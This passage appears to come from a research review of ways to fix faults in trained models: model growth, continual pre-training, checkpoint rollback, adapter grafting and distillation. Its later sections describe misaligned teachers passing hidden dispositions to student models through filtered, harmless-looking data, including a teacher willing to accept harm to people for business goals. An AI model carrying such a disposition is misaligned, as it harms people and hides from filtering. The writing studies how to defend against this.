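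*μpscaling small models* (2026) compares models grown from smaller ones with models trained from scratch. A grown GPT-2 language model matched the lowest loss of a fresh one using 17% of the compute the fresh model took to reach it, or 45% when the total included training the smaller model. For a ResNet image classifier, the figures were 50% and 75%. Growing the model therefore took less compute even when the smaller one had to be trained first. But these comparisons end once the grown model matches the fresh one, so they do not show which would be better after much longer training.

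Growing a smaller model into a larger one seems to suit short training runs best. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) found that doubling a model's size saved time most reliably, and that training from scratch was more efficient beyond a certain increase in size. The savings were largest below 20 tokens per weight and shrank with longer training. Many small models, including Llama 3 8B, now train on far more tokens per weight.

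The only estimates for very large models are extrapolations from smaller ones. Liew and Kato estimate that doubling the size of a model with 100 billion weights is worthwhile up to about 13 trillion tokens, assuming that the two training stages are equally long and that the first stage's compute isn't counted. Beyond that, a model of the larger size trained from scratch on as many tokens as the second stage would do better. This estimate is rough at best because it comes from models at most a hundredth as large.

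### Eleven years of web pages

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested ways to keep a model up to date without changing its size, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They pre-trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it every month with new pages. In some versions, half of each month's training replayed older pages. In some, the peak learning rate also fell from month to month.

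The alternative was to train a new model from scratch about every two years, on pages from all the months so far. The table gives the average loss relative to the model retrained in July 2024, so lower is better. "Same month" means pages from the month of the latest update. For the retrained series, it means testing the most recent model available at the time.

| Method | Total tokens (billions) | Earlier months | Same month | Later months |
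|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models trained from scratch | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |
| Monthly updates, new pages only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Monthly updates, half replay | 440 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half replay and a falling learning rate | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Half replay and a falling learning rate | 220 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |

When half of its training data was replayed old data and its learning rate fell over time, the updated model almost matched the retrained series on old pages and beat it on new ones, using 2.6 times less compute. Part of its advantage on new pages came from its monthly updates, since a retrained model could be up to two years out of date.

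Updating saves tokens only if the developer needs a current model throughout those years. The last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated one. A developer who wanted a single model in July 2024 and had no old weights would have done better to train from scratch, because updating with a total of 220 billion tokens gave worse results.

Whether updating worked better than retraining depended on the use. On documentation for NumPy, an old programming library, the retrained series had the lowest loss. On documentation for PyTorch, a newer one, updating on new pages alone did better than retraining, and replay made the results worse. On a set of 22 general tests, the last retrained model scored 50.6%, compared with 50.1% for half replay and 49.3% when the learning rate also fell.

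Some of this gap may come from starting with pages from a single month in 2013. When Li and colleagues trained the 2013 weights on all the later months mixed together, the model scored 49.9%. That is 0.7 points below the retrained model, and scores varied by about 0.3 points between repeated runs, so any lasting harm from starting from the old weights was small.

The updated models also learned facts that had changed. On edited Wikipedia passages, the version with half replay and a falling learning rate had a relative loss of 0.027 on names from the same month, compared with 0.035 for the retrained series. But the test measured how well models predicted the new names, so a model could do well on it and still give an old answer when asked.

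### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If a fault appeared late in training, a developer may not need to start again from random weights, because an earlier checkpoint keeps most of the model's training and may not have the fault. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared checkpoints from one model's pre-training. After the same post-training on mathematics, the checkpoint saved at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while the one at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final ones, including the one after mid-training. The extra training had improved performance only on data like the training data.

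The researchers chose this checkpoint because it generalised well on a small set of tests, not because of its age. Choosing a checkpoint only because it is older would be risky, since generalisation can both improve and worsen during pre-training.

An earlier checkpoint can perform worse than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models trained on only 20 or 40 billion tokens in total. The checkpoints did worse on general tests and mathematics, partly because their learning rate had not yet decayed. A developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint should therefore expect to train it further before judging the result.

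Going back to an earlier checkpoint normally means repeating all the later stages. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, called grafting. The researchers trained an adapter on the mid-trained checkpoint of OLMo-3-32B to give it new beliefs about animal welfare, then added the same adapter to later, post-trained checkpoints. It worked on all of them without making their answers incoherent. Adapters trained after instruction tuning did not transfer as well.

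But the grafted belief was weaker than one trained directly into the final model. The final conversational model scored 42.4 on the researchers' scale with the graft and 57.0 with direct training. The version trained to reason at length scored 51.0 and 55.1. Grafting is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to correct several later models at once.

Later training may weaken the correction, whichever method the developer chooses. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) points out that a model can end up refusing more harmful requests either because it refused more of them to begin with or because it lost less of this behaviour afterwards. Testing only the finished model would not show which reason applies.

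### Distilling into a fresh network

A developer can also keep what the old model can do but discard its weights. The developer first trains the old model to stop showing an unwanted ability, then uses its outputs to train a network that starts from random weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether the new network picks up the unwanted ability.

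They began with an ideal case. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable, and did the same with a network that started from random weights. Finally, they trained the English-only model and its two copies on Korean for 500 steps.

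The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the others. The network that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. These first two models had matched the same outputs, so the difference must have come from the weights that the formerly bilingual model had inherited. The same thing happened when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

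Developers rarely have a perfect model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also used three standard methods of suppressing an ability. In each case, distilling the suppressed model into a fresh network made the ability slower to return. Sometimes the fresh network was almost as resistant as a model whose training data had never included the ability. Distillation worked less well when the suppression had been poor. In the arithmetic test, for example, one method left the suppressed model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep.

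Training a fresh network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the suppressed model with a form of shrink-and-perturb, then training it to match the suppressed model's outputs. Heavier damage made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but the distillation longer. At the strongest settings, the resulting model was as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. The developers also needed to label only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

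The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model. The method made hazardous knowledge about biology and cyberattacks slower to return, but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the student had too little training, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training used.

### Traits that distillation carries over

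In those experiments, the teacher had stopped showing the unwanted ability. A teacher that still has a bad disposition can pass it on, even through answers that seem harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4.1 model that training on insecure code had made misaligned wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment. A student with the same base model, trained on the remaining solutions, still gave misaligned answers to about 8% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

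This is subliminal learning, which mostly depends on a shared base model, so a network trained from scratch should be safe from it. The transfer may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that animal preferences passed between Qwen models only at some LoRA ranks and not with full fine-tuning. The effect usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. The paper mostly studied simple preferences in two small models, so its results do not rule out the transfer of misalignment.

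More recent evidence shows that a different base is not always enough. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one more willing to accept harm to people to meet a business goal and the other less willing. Both versions answered the same questions on science and other technical subjects. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to fine-tune models from three other lines, each with its own pre-trained weights.

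The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm in tests where doing so had a business cost. The last column shows the results when training ignored the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen differently.

| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) | Gap without those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 | 19.6 |
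| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 | 9.5 |

Ignoring the same number of random tokens did not close the gap, so the students picked up the disposition partly from small differences in wording. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove it. The students avoided harm more often after preference training, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher still avoided it less often than those taught by the original model. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and one of its students showed almost none.

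The variety of the questions may explain why the disposition passed to other model families here but animal preferences mostly did not. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models is possible when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. Number sequences are very narrow, while Tang and Yen used thousands of questions from many fields.

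Letting the student write its own answers does not solve the problem either. Tang and Yen found a smaller but significant gap when the teacher only scored the student's text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment can also transfer this way.

These results favour correcting the teacher before distilling it. Lee and colleagues found that fresh students did not learn abilities their teachers had stopped showing. In Tang and Yen's experiment, students picked up dispositions that their teachers still had. Neither experiment tested the case that matters most for safety, in which a fresh network is taught by a model whose bad disposition has been suppressed.

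If a student has inherited a trait from a teacher with the same base model, it may be possible to remove the trait without knowing what it is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight changes produced by several datasets from one teacher. The datasets covered different tasks but all carried the trait, so it appeared as a common direction in the weight changes. Removing that direction suppressed animal preferences with almost no effect on the student's other abilities.

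### Matching the remedy to the fault

Training from scratch is the most expensive remedy, and it does not help if the new run uses the same faulty data. For each kind of fault, the table lists the cheapest remedy that has experimental support. Most of these remedies require the developer to know what the fault is, and several have been tested only on small models.

| Fault | Cheapest remedy shown to work | Evidence and limits |
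|---|---|---|
| A known bias in a classifier | Fine-tune all layers on data that balance or contradict it | Wang and Russakovsky; did not fully work in Salman and colleagues' test with faces |
| A few false facts | Fine-tune on the right answers, with a penalty for preferring the old ones | Nguyen and colleagues; related facts may stay wrong |
| Knowledge that is out of date throughout | Continual pre-training with replay | Li and colleagues; too much replay hurts on fast-changing subjects |
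| A tendency to act as badly behaved AI systems do in the training text | Add text about well-behaved AI late in training | Tice and colleagues; measured with two-option questions |
| An unwanted ability that returns after suppression | Suppress it, then distil into a partly randomised copy | Lee and colleagues; 60% to 80% of the cost of retraining in small models |
| An unknown trait from a teacher with the same base | Remove the direction common to several weight updates | Egan and colleagues; tested on animal preferences |
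| Lower accuracy after a warm start | Use data augmentation and a learning-rate schedule, then shrink-and-perturb if a large gap remains | Ash and Adams, and *DASH*; needs the old data |
| Loss of plasticity after many tasks | Replace little-used units, or reset the last layers | Dohare and colleagues, and Nikishin and colleagues; resetting layers needs stored data |
| A base model that fine-tunes badly after very long pre-training | Fine-tune an earlier checkpoint | Springer and colleagues, in OLMo-1B; needs saved checkpoints |
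| A grown model that improves too slowly in a long run | Train the larger model from scratch | Liew and Kato, for growth from 0.5 to 1 billion weights |
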